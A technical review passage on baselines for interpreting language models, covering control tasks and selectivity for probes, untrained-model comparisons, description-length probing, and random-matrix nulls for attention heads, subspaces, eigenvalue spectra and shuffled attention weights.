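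Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make MLPs more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better. The smaller MLP still labelled 97.2% of parts of speech correctly, while its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%.

Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This doesn't mean the second layer is a better source of grammar, because selectivity can rise when a layer retains less information about word identity, as with the inflection scores of Li and Subramani.

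Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task. The best possible solution to the task is a lookup table that stores each training word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves a lot of it. The objection is fair if the aim is to extract as much information as possible from a layer, but it has less force if the aim is to find out what the layer contributes beyond the identity of the word.

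A different objection comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They did without a separate classifier and instead trained a prefix, a series of extra vectors that they placed before the input of a frozen GPT-2 Small. The model then had to produce the label as its next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

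| Method | Trained: parts of speech | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: parts of speech | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Most frequent tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | | 12.58 | 6.58 |

The control task suggests that the prefix memorises the most of the three methods, but the random-model baseline suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. Li and colleagues attribute this conflict to the control task, arguing that its score depends on the model as well as the probe, since all three methods did much worse on it when GPT-2 had random weights.

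A control score does depend on the vectors as well as the probe, but the low scores on the random model don't prove that the prefix learns little from its training data. The prefix works by steering the model's own computation, and a random network may have no useful computation to steer. In the trained model, the same prefix learned three quarters of an arbitrary list.

Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same layer. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity can come from accuracy on the linguistic task or on the control task, so researchers should report both. Running both tasks on an untrained model also helps. On the random GPT-2, the MLP scores 47.89% on the linguistic task and 45.71% on random tags, so the first score is weak evidence that the model encodes grammar.

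### Three kinds of untrained model

"Untrained" can mean several things. In a fully random model, all the weights are random, including the input embeddings. Some researchers keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, as Arps and colleagues did with BERT. A third version also keeps the trained embeddings but uses random orthonormal matrices. These rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so less information is lost as the vectors pass through the layers.

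Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how well probes can do on fully random networks. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and trained probes to predict parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares probe accuracy, in per cent, on the first layer of a trained language model and of an untrained network. The last column of each group gives the accuracy of always choosing the tag that a word had most often in the training data.

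| Probe's training data | Parts of speech: trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag | Supertags: trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the trained model beats the untrained network by only 3 points on part-of-speech tagging. The lead grows to 20 points with 1% of the data, and the untrained network then does worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained one, so the trained models' lead in tagging can't come from preserving their neighbours'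 identities better.

Accuracy also varied by layer in the untrained networks. Parts of speech were easier to decode from the first layer (93.7%) than from the second (90.5%), although neither layer had been trained. A drop in accuracy from lower to higher layers of a trained model may therefore be due partly to the architecture. However, the drop depends on how the weights are randomized. In a version of ELMo with random orthonormal layers, part-of-speech accuracy was 95.7% at both layers.

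For transformers, the broadest comparison comes from Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They probed case, gender, number and tense in 42 languages, with 247 tasks in all. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Version of the model | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
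| Fully random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| No model, most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Probes do so well on random networks because these networks preserve the identity of the input word. A random model's embedding of "flight" is arbitrary but the same in every sentence, and random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly orthogonal, so a probe can easily tell words apart. A transformer also carries the embedding forward, because each layer adds its output to its input. A probe that can identify a word can usually predict its part of speech, since choosing each word's most frequent tag is right for about 90% of words in running English text.

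Acs and colleagues put no target word in both the training and test sets, so their probes could not memorise whole words. But multilingual BERT splits these words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probes nearly always used the last piece, so they could probably learn the random vector of a common ending such as "-ed". Hiding neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the random models' accuracy by less than one point, so context hardly mattered.

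Random layers can even make the input harder to use. A probe on multilingual BERT's trained embeddings scored about 80%, but only 73.5% when random layers were added. Beating a model with random layers therefore doesn't prove that the trained layers add anything to the embeddings, so researchers should also test the embeddings alone. Acs and colleagues preferred a still harder baseline, a small network that read the sentence letter by letter and learned only from each task's 2,000 training examples. It scored 85.0%, 5.4 points below multilingual BERT.

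Any single untrained model is also just one random draw, so a p-value requires many of them.

### Description length

The results so far suggest that part of a trained model's advantage is that a probe needs fewer examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this into a score. They imagine a sender who knows the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

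If both sides share a model that gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for it. A label with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. The two sides don't start with a trained probe, so the *online code* makes them train it along the way:

1. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. With K equally likely labels, this costs t₁ log₂ K bits.
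2. Both sides train the same probe on this block, starting from the same random seed.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has all the labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block. Here is an invented example with 100 labels of four kinds:

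| Labels | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–40 | 41–100 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per label, layer A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 55 |
| Bits per label, layer B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 77 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the one for layer B needs more examples to get there, so encoding the labels with it takes 22 more bits. Without any probe, the labels would take 200 bits.

Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which charges for the probe's weights directly. The two codes mostly agreed.

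Description length is most useful with control tasks. On ELMo's input embeddings, an MLP scored 96.3% on random tags and only 93.7% on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The probe could learn the random tags, but only with far more examples. The description-length result was also stable across random seeds, whereas the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers was not.

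Voita and Titov then compared trained ELMo with the orthonormal version. The table gives results for the first layer, with the online code in kilobits. The last two columns divide the random model's errors and code length by those of the trained model:

| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Code: trained | Code: random | Error ratio | Code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
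| Names | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Semantic relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

On the first four tasks, the accuracies are less than 4 points apart, but the random model's codes are 27% to 53% longer. Voita and Titov were looking for this separation, but much of it comes from comparing accuracy in points and code length in percentages. On parts of speech, a gap of 2.1 points means that the random model makes almost twice as many errors, and in five of the seven tasks the error ratio is at least as large as the code ratio. The two codes also sometimes give different results. For coreference in the second layer, the variational code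 was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that description length is needed for large datasets. For a simple probe with p weights and n examples, the part of the description length that encodes the probe is roughly (p/2) log n. This part is the same for trained and random vectors of equal width, so only how well the probe fits the data can differ. Their argument doesn't apply to small datasets.

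### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues question whether probing can measure information at all. They define the information that a representation R carries about a label T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A basic theorem states that processing data cannot add information, so BERT's vectors can't contain more about syntax than the sentence they came from. They probably contain no less either. Two different sentences almost never get exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The sentence and its vectors then carry the same amount of information.

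The same reasoning applies to every layer, and to an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe that received all of a sentence's vectors would score the same at every layer. A single word's hidden state can gain information from context through attention, but it can't contain more information than the whole sentence.

In practice, a probe's errors make its estimate of the information too low, which is why Pimentel and colleagues favour complex probes. To measure what context adds, they subtract the estimate for a *control function*, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word:

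gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

One study compared multilingual BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT had a clear advantage in only five languages. The largest estimated gain was in Korean, at 8.8% of the total uncertainty about part of speech. The estimate for Turkish was −4.2%. A true gain can't be negative, so the probe must have fitted BERT's vectors less well than the fixed ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the estimate is accurate only if the probe fits both inputs about equally well. For types of dependency link, BERT was ahead in all 11 languages, with the largest gain, 12.2%, in English.

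The usual reply is that probing measures how easily information can be extracted. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Likewise, a later layer can only use information that its own limited operations can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation but point out that "easy" needs a definition, and that counting a probe's layers is not enough to provide one.

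Description length is one such definition, and Hernandez and Andreas (2021) offer another in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. They compressed hidden states to find the smallest number of dimensions from which an MLP came within 5 points of its best accuracy. At layer 8 of BERT-Base, 7 dimensions were enough for parts of speech, while the control task needed 256. Dependency edges were an exception, since the real task needed 13 dimensions and the control 12. Hernandez and Andreas suspect this control task is too easy because it has only three rules.

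In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a mathematical reason for using linear probes. They prove that if two models always produce the same output scores, their final hidden states differ, under mild conditions, only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A property shouldn't appear or disappear with such a change of coordinates, so the family of probes should be unaffected by it. If the family must also be a vector space of finite dimension, only polynomials up to a fixed degree qualify, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. This result depends heavily on the vector-space requirement, which excludes MLPs of a fixed width even though that family is also unaffected by the change. The proof about equivalent models covers only the final layer, whereas most linguistic claims are about the middle layers.

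### Majority class, length and repeated examples

Some of the most useful baselines need no model. In the coreference data that Li and colleagues used, 78.33% of the pairs have the label "false". All three of their methods scored 78.33% on the random GPT-2, so they had learned only to give the most frequent answer. Compared with a chance level of 50%, that score would have looked like a success.

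Sentence length matters for any property that adds up over a sentence. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, predicted 68 features of sentences from each layer of BERT-Base. As a baseline, they took the rank correlation between each feature and the number of words. These are some of the averages:

| Features | BERT | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
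| All 68 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Vocabulary richness | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Verb structure | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Shape of the syntax tree | 0.78 | 0.70 |

BERT scores equally well on vocabulary and tree shape, but sentence length can explain most of the tree-shape score and little of the vocabulary score. The remaining gap of 0.08 doesn't show how much BERT encodes about trees beyond length, but comparing sentences of equal length would.

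Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for a similar shortcut in 17 datasets for edge probing, the method of Tenney and colleagues. Many test examples also occur in the training data. They removed these from the test sets and compared BERT with a fully random copy. The table gives accuracies for MLP probes in per cent. The figures for the full test sets follow from the published scores and percentage drops:

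| Dataset | Test examples removed | BERT: full | BERT: filtered | Random: full | Random: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97 | 97 | 84 | 83 | 49 |
| Names (OntoNotes) | 71 | 89 | 85 | 60 | 39 |
| Type of dependency link (Penn Treebank) | 62 | 93 | 87 | 65 | 44 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 51 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68 | 90 | 87 | 82 | 80 |
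| Semantic relations (SemEval) | 3 | 66 | 65 | 26 | 26 |

For parts of speech, BERT's lead grows from 14 points to 35. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define the removed examples as those with only one label in the training data, but 97% of examples is too many for that, because choosing each word's most frequent tag gets only 89.9% right on this corpus. They probably removed every word that the probe had seen before. The filtered set would then contain only new words, most of them rare, and part of BERT's lead would come from its trained embeddings rather than its use of context.

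The filter barely changes the scores for predicting whether two words are linked. The random model is still right 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so this dataset must contain some other shortcut. It may be the syntactic role each word usually has, since "the", for example, almost never has dependents.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra found clear gaps between trained and random models, while Voita and Titov found small ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute the difference to repeated examples, but the kind of random model probably matters just as much. On the semantic relations dataset, which has hardly any repeats, the fully random BERT scored 26%, while ELMo with trained embeddings and random layers scored 69%.

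### Which baseline answers which question

The baselines for probes are not interchangeable. For attention heads and weight matrices, random matrices have a similar function.

| Baseline | Question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | Does the probe do more than repeat the commonest answer? | Whether it only recognises words |
| Most frequent label of each word | Does the score exceed what a word list can achieve? | Whether neighbouring words or the model's layers make the difference |
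| Sentence length | Is the property more than a by-product of length? | Whether other surface features explain it |
| Test set without repeated examples | Does the probe succeed on examples it can't have memorised? | Whether endings or other shortcuts remain |
| Control task | How well can this probe memorise arbitrary labels from this layer? | Whether a change in selectivity comes from grammar or from word identity |
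| Trained embeddings alone | Do the layers add anything to the input vectors? | Whether simple mixing of neighbouring words would add as much |
| Trained embeddings under random layers | Does training the layers matter? | How much information the random layers destroy |
| Trained embeddings under random orthonormal layers | Does training matter when the random layers preserve more of the input? | Whether the embeddings already contain the property |
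| Fully random model | Does training matter at all? | Whether the embeddings or the layers learned the property |
| Description length of real and random labels | How much data or how large a probe does the score require? | Whether the model itself uses the information |

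## Random matrices as baselines for heads and representations

Many measures of heads and hidden states involve no probe, so control tasks can't serve as their baseline. Some count how often a head promotes the right word, some compare the directions that two heads use, and others find the directions in which hidden states vary most. To judge whether a measured value is high, researchers often compute the same measure on a random matrix, a grid of numbers drawn from a probability distribution. This gives the measure's value when there is no structure.

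The value expected by chance is often not zero. The cosine between two random vectors of 768 numbers is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. But a researcher who compares one random vector with 768 others and keeps the best match will typically get about 0.12.

### Random weights in place of a head

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out what heads do from their weights alone, without running any text through them. Their method, MAPS, computes a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

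M = E W U

E contains the token embeddings, W combines the head's value and output matrices, and U turns a hidden state into a score for every next token. The entry for tokens s and t in their product measures how much the head raises the score of t when it attends to s.

To test for a relation, Elhelo and Geva took a list of word pairs, such as "big" and "bigger", and computed the share of pairs in which the second word has one of the k highest scores in the first word's row. For GPT-2, k was 10 for most relations. GPT-2's list of adjectives and comparatives has 48 pairs, so a head that ranks the right comparative in the top 10 for 12 of them scores 25%. They counted a head as a relation head if it scored at least 15% on any relation. The relations include past tenses, pronouns, synonyms and capital cities.

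Ten tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would include the right one only 0.02% of the time, far below the 15% threshold. That figure assumes that all tokens are equally likely to score highly, which is not true of real embeddings, so Elhelo and Geva kept the trained embeddings and replaced W with independent random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights in that layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed the threshold, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

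The five matrices may have passed because some relations have few different answers. GPT-2's list for pronouns has 253 pairs, such as "viewers" and "they", but English has only a handful of pronouns. A random matrix that happens to rank "they" highly in most rows gets many pairs right.

Elhelo and Geva ran this test because they worried that the scores might reflect similar embeddings rather than the head's function. Random matrices can't settle that question, because a random matrix maps "big" to an arbitrary direction and is no more likely to promote "bigger" than an unrelated word. A matrix that copied its input unchanged would promote tokens similar to "big", probably including "bigger", so scoring it would show how much similarity alone can explain.

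The random matrices also differ from real heads in rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. A head in GPT-2 XL reduces 1,600 numbers to 64, so its W has a rank of at most 64, whereas a random 1,600 × 1,600 matrix has a rank of 1,600. Multiplying a random 1,600 × 64 matrix by a random 64 × 1,600 matrix would produce a random matrix with the same maximum rank as a head's W.

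Elhelo and Geva also used other trained heads as a baseline, which is harder to beat than random numbers. In Pythia-12B, switching off the heads with the highest scores for comparatives lowered the model's accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%. Switching off the same number of other heads lowered it only to 82%.

### Overlap between random subspaces

In each GPT-2 Small head, the query, key and value matrices each reduce the hidden state from 768 numbers to 64, and the output matrix turns 64 numbers back into 768. Each matrix therefore reads from or writes to its own 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. If an earlier head writes to the subspace that a later head reads from, it can influence the later head.

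Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured how much these subspaces overlap. They describe each subspace by k perpendicular vectors of length 1 and add up the squared dot products between the two sets:

overlap = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and k if they are identical. If both are spanned by coordinate axes, it equals the number of axes they share.

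The average for two random subspaces follows in three steps:

1. Rotate the space so that u₁ to u_k are the first k coordinate axes. The dot product uᵢ · vⱼ is then simply the i-th entry of vⱼ.
2. Each vⱼ has length 1, so its d squared entries sum to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared entry averages 1/d.
3. The overlap is the sum of k × k such entries, so it averages k²/d.

For two random planes through the origin in three-dimensional space, the formula gives 2²/3, or 4/3. Direct calculation gives the same total, since the planes always share a line, which contributes 1, and the remaining pair of directions contributes 1/3 on average.

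For k = 64 and d = 768, the expected overlap is 4,096/768 = 5.33, or 8.3% of the maximum. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.11 here. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and the largest overlap among that many random pairs would be about 5.75. Using this largest value as the baseline accounts for the number of pairs searched, as a Bonferroni correction would. An overlap of 7 would therefore be far beyond chance, although it would be only 11% of the maximum.

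Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the distribution of real overlaps with the random distribution for all 16 pairings of query, key, value and output weights. The overlaps between the query weights of different heads were furthest from random. The overlaps between output weights and the query, key or value weights of later heads were also far from random, as expected if heads pass information to one another. The overlaps between value weights and the output weights of later heads were closest to random.

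Even for that pairing, the real overlaps had a noticeably different spread from the random ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests that use the random distribution as the null hypothesis, and recommend building a baseline from the observed weights.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied random subspaces to word classes. They took 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They averaged the hidden states of each word in each class and split the result into parts:

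average for word i in class c = overall mean + word part + class part + interaction

The interaction is the part specific to a combination, such as "walk" as a verb, that follows from neither "walk" nor verbs in general. They measured what share of one part's squared length lies in the directions of another part. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with 200 random subspaces of the same dimension.

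In six models, the word parts' overlap with the class direction was between 0.3% and 0.7%, which was 3.9 to 13.0 times their overlap with a random direction. In a model with 2,048 numbers per hidden state, a random direction captures on average 1/2,048 of a vector's squared length, or 0.05%, so even 13 times chance is only 0.6%. Houghton and colleagues therefore describe the word and class parts as nearly perpendicular.

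For the interaction, the multiples were similar, at 3.5 to 11.2 times chance, but the overlap was far larger, with 7% to 24% of the interaction in the directions of the word and class parts. A multiple of chance therefore means little unless the overlap is also reported.

### The eigenvalues of pure noise

Researchers also look for structure in the *eigenvalues* of a covariance matrix. These are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the data vary most. A few large eigenvalues suggest the data have a simple structure, but noise also produces unequal eigenvalues.

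Suppose that N words each have p measurements, all independent and with the same variance σ². The true variance is σ² in every direction, but in a finite sample some directions vary more by luck. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the result when N and p are large. Almost all eigenvalues then lie between two edges:

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(p/N))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(p/N))²

For hidden states of 768 numbers and a sample of 3,072 words, p/N is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. With σ² = 1, the edges are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. Noise alone can therefore produce one direction with nine times the variance of another. Researchers call the eigenvalues between the edges the bulk and those outside them outliers.

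A study of questionnaires shows how accurate the formula is. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used three language models to turn 50 items of a personality test, such as "I am the life of the party", into embeddings. To decide how many groups of related items there were, they compared the eigenvalues of the items' similarity matrix with those for random embeddings. Their threshold for the largest eigenvalue was the 95th percentile of 100 random results. Here p is the number of items and N is the number of entries in each embedding:

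| Model | Entries per embedding | λ₊ from the formula | Threshold from random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1,024 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2,560 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The threshold depends only on the number of items and the length of the embeddings, so it would be the same for 50 recipes with embeddings of the same length. It can also affect how many groups are kept. With the smallest model, Yanitski and Westbury kept three because the fourth eigenvalue, 1.370, was just below its threshold of 1.372.

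### Weak signals hidden in the bulk

A real pattern doesn't always produce an outlier. Suppose half of the 3,072 words in the sample are nouns and half are verbs, and the average noun and average verb each lie a distance m from the overall mean, in opposite directions. This adds m² to the variance along the line between the two averages. In the standard version of this problem, an outlier appears only if m² is greater than √(p/N), which is 0.5 here. If m² is 1, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.5, just outside the bulk. If m² is 0.4, the largest eigenvalue stays at the bulk's edge of 2.25, and its direction is almost unrelated to the difference between nouns and verbs.

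A probe can still find this difference because it is trained on labelled words. A simple probe subtracts the average verb vector from the average noun vector and classifies new words by their position along that direction. With m² = 0.4 and 3,072 labelled words, it would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The absence of an outlier is therefore no evidence that a property can't be decoded.

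Real text complicates the calculation because words recur. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) analyses a model in which all sequences draw their tokens from a fixed list of V embeddings. Each embedding is noise plus a signal that separates two classes of words. If δ is the number of entries in an embedding divided by V, the signal produces an outlier only if its strength relative to the noise exceeds δ + √δ. For embeddings with 768 entries and a vocabulary of 3,072 words, this threshold is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. More text doesn't lower it, because every new sentence reuses the same noisy embeddings. A limited number of sequences is a second obstacle to detecting the signal.

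A researcher who applies the Marchenko-Pastur law to a million tokens of text might set N to a million and get an upper edge of 1.06. But if those tokens contain only 3,072 different words, and context has little effect on their vectors, the actual edge is about 2.25. Many eigenvalues would then look like outliers even though they reflect only the chance positions of the word vectors.

Whether a signal is detectable can also depend on how a researcher pools the tokens. In one of Seddik's cases, the first L of T positions share a signal and the rest are unrelated. For L = 5 and T = 20, averaging over all positions gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, while averaging over only the first five gives a ratio of 5.

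### The spectra of trained weights

The same law applies to weight matrices, which consist of independent random numbers before training. Researchers usually describe them by their *singular values*, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For an m × n matrix with m ≤ n, the edges of the singular values' range are σ√n(1 ± √(m/n)). In BERT-Base, the matrix at the start of the feed-forward part turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so the ratio m/n is again 0.25. Before training, its singular values should lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n.

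Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the trained weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama with the random-matrix prediction. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the prediction. In Pythia, a layer near the output had many more large singular values than one near the input.

Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers relate to the data by comparing the corresponding directions with the main directions of variation in the matrix's input vectors. In the feed-forward matrix of BERT's block 10, the best matches for directions outside the bulk had cosines above 0.5, compared with the 0.12 expected for random directions. The matches were much weaker inside the bulk. Pythia's attention-output matrix in the same block had neither outliers nor good matches.

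Some of the outlying singular values in BERT were unusually small. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest singular values, which compression methods often discard as unimportant, made the models worse at predicting text. The damage was greatest after fine-tuning. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to match the data within the first 1,000 training updates, while those with small ones did so much later.

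The law can reveal small outliers only in rectangular matrices. For a square matrix, m/n is 1 and the lower edge is 0, so no singular value can fall below it. BERT's query matrices are square, so their smallest singular values can't stand out in this test, whatever information they carry.

A random-looking spectrum also doesn't prove that a matrix has learned nothing. Weak changes can go unnoticed in the bulk of the spectrum, and singular values contain no information about directions. Rotating a matrix's output leaves its singular values the same but changes which later heads can read that output. For example, the singular values of the attention-output matrices look almost random in the three models that Staats and colleagues studied, yet in GPT-2 Small the output weights overlap with the weights of later heads in a clearly non-random way.

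### Shuffled attention weights

Attention needs a different kind of random matrix because the softmax makes every row sum to 1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average weight is therefore always 0.01. Trained heads often put most of their attention on a single token, but if a researcher drew random numbers between 0 and 1 and divided each row by its sum, the largest weight in a row would be only about 0.02.

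Untrained models have a similar problem. Their attention scores tend to be close together, so the softmax gives every token a weight near the average. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, Vig, Madani and colleagues measured how often a head's strong attention connects related amino acids, such as two that touch when the protein folds. They ignored all weights below a cut-off. The untrained models had no weights above it, so they shuffled the trained model's attention weights as a baseline instead.

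Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, so the same number pass the cut-off, but it changes which tokens receive them. In the invented matrix for "United canceled the flight", the row for "the" has the weights 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80, and the largest is on the correct word, "flight". If a researcher shuffles each row separately, the 0.80 is equally likely to fall on any of the four words. The chance that all three dependents still have their largest weight on the correct word is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6%.

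Shuffling also removes a head's preference for certain positions, which makes the null too easy to beat. In the data of Clark and colleagues, a head that always attends to the next word would find the right noun for 68.3% of adjectives, but for only 5% after shuffling within 20-word sentences. The head would therefore pass the test easily without responding to syntax.

Exchanging attention matrices between sentences of the same length would be a stricter test. It would preserve each head's tendency to attend to neighbouring words and special markers, and remove only the connection to the particular words. In a decoder, it would also keep all the weight on tokens the model can attend to, whereas careless shuffling would move some of it to later tokens.

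### Why beating independent noise is a weak result

Vectors of independent random numbers have no correlations and vary equally in all directions. Hidden states and embeddings differ from them in both respects, whether or not they contain the property under study, so almost any measure will distinguish real vectors from independent noise.

The questionnaire study by Yanitski and Westbury shows that such a comparison can establish little. With the largest model, the cosines between the 50 items were all positive, from 0.394 to 0.938, while those between random embeddings were close to 0. The researchers then described the similarities with five factors (underlying dimensions, each shared by a group of items) and measured the typical error, which by convention is good below about 0.08. The error was 0.032 for the real items but only 0.012 to 0.013 for the random embeddings, because similarities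 near zero leave almost nothing to describe. The real items did better than all 100 random sets on another measure, which rates how cleanly the factors divide the items. Yanitski and Westbury conclude only that the items are not random, and they call their random embeddings a weak baseline.

The problem is clearest in the largest eigenvalue, which was 29.63, about 24 times the random threshold of 1.23. If every pair of the 50 items had a similarity of 0.58, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 49 × 0.58, or about 29.4. Nearly all of the excess over the threshold therefore comes from what the items have in common, perhaps because they are all short English statements about oneself.

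Allowing for this common similarity would change the other thresholds too. The first eigenvalue is 29.63 out of a total of 50, so the other 49 average 0.42. If the rest of each embedding were independent noise, the upper edge for these eigenvalues would be about 0.42 × 1.23, or 0.51. Yanitski and Westbury kept five factors, but the first ten eigenvalues are all at least 0.70, so all ten would pass this threshold. Real embeddings also vary more in some directions than in others, and allowing for that would raise the threshold. The number of factors therefore depends heavily on which features of the real data the random data share.

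A baseline that is too simple can also make a head look better than it is. Xiao and colleagues built discourse trees from one head that were far better than trees built from random matrices, but worse than trees that link every unit to the one before it.

### Random baselines that preserve more

A better null model keeps everything about the data except the relation being tested. For hidden states, it could use random vectors with the same average and the same correlations between entries as the real ones. For a weight matrix, a researcher could keep the singular values and randomise only the singular vectors. The random orthonormal layers in ELMo follow a similar idea.

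Shuffling labels is often simpler. Yanitski and Westbury kept the real embeddings and randomly reassigned the 50 items to the five personality traits 1,000 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between factors and traits was 0.527 for the real assignment and at most 0.292 for the random ones. This is much better evidence than the comparison with random embeddings, because shuffling the labels leaves the similarities between items unchanged.

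Houghton and colleagues did something similar to test whether the interaction contains information about word class. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell each word's noun and verb uses apart. The probe was 94% accurate at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, but accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word. The shuffled version had the same words, hidden states and number of examples per class, so none of these can explain the difference.

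MAPS could use the same approach by keeping the real head and mixing up the pairs, so that "big" goes with "higher" and "high" with "bigger". A head that promotes comparatives in general would score about as well as before, and only a head that connects each adjective with its own comparative would score lower. For pronouns, mixing the pairs would reveal heads that promote "they" after almost any noun.

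Some effects appear only when a network learns, so no random matrix can reproduce them. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class add up without interacting. Networks with a nonlinear step still developed a measurable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from noise. The interaction was small, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks, but it came from the network and its training rather than from the language.

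A null can also preserve too much of a head's behavior. Syntactic relations are correlated with word distance in English, so a null that keeps a head's exact distance preferences also keeps some of its success on syntax. A head that doesn't outperform this null may still be useful for finding objects or adjectives, but there is no evidence that it responds to anything other than position.

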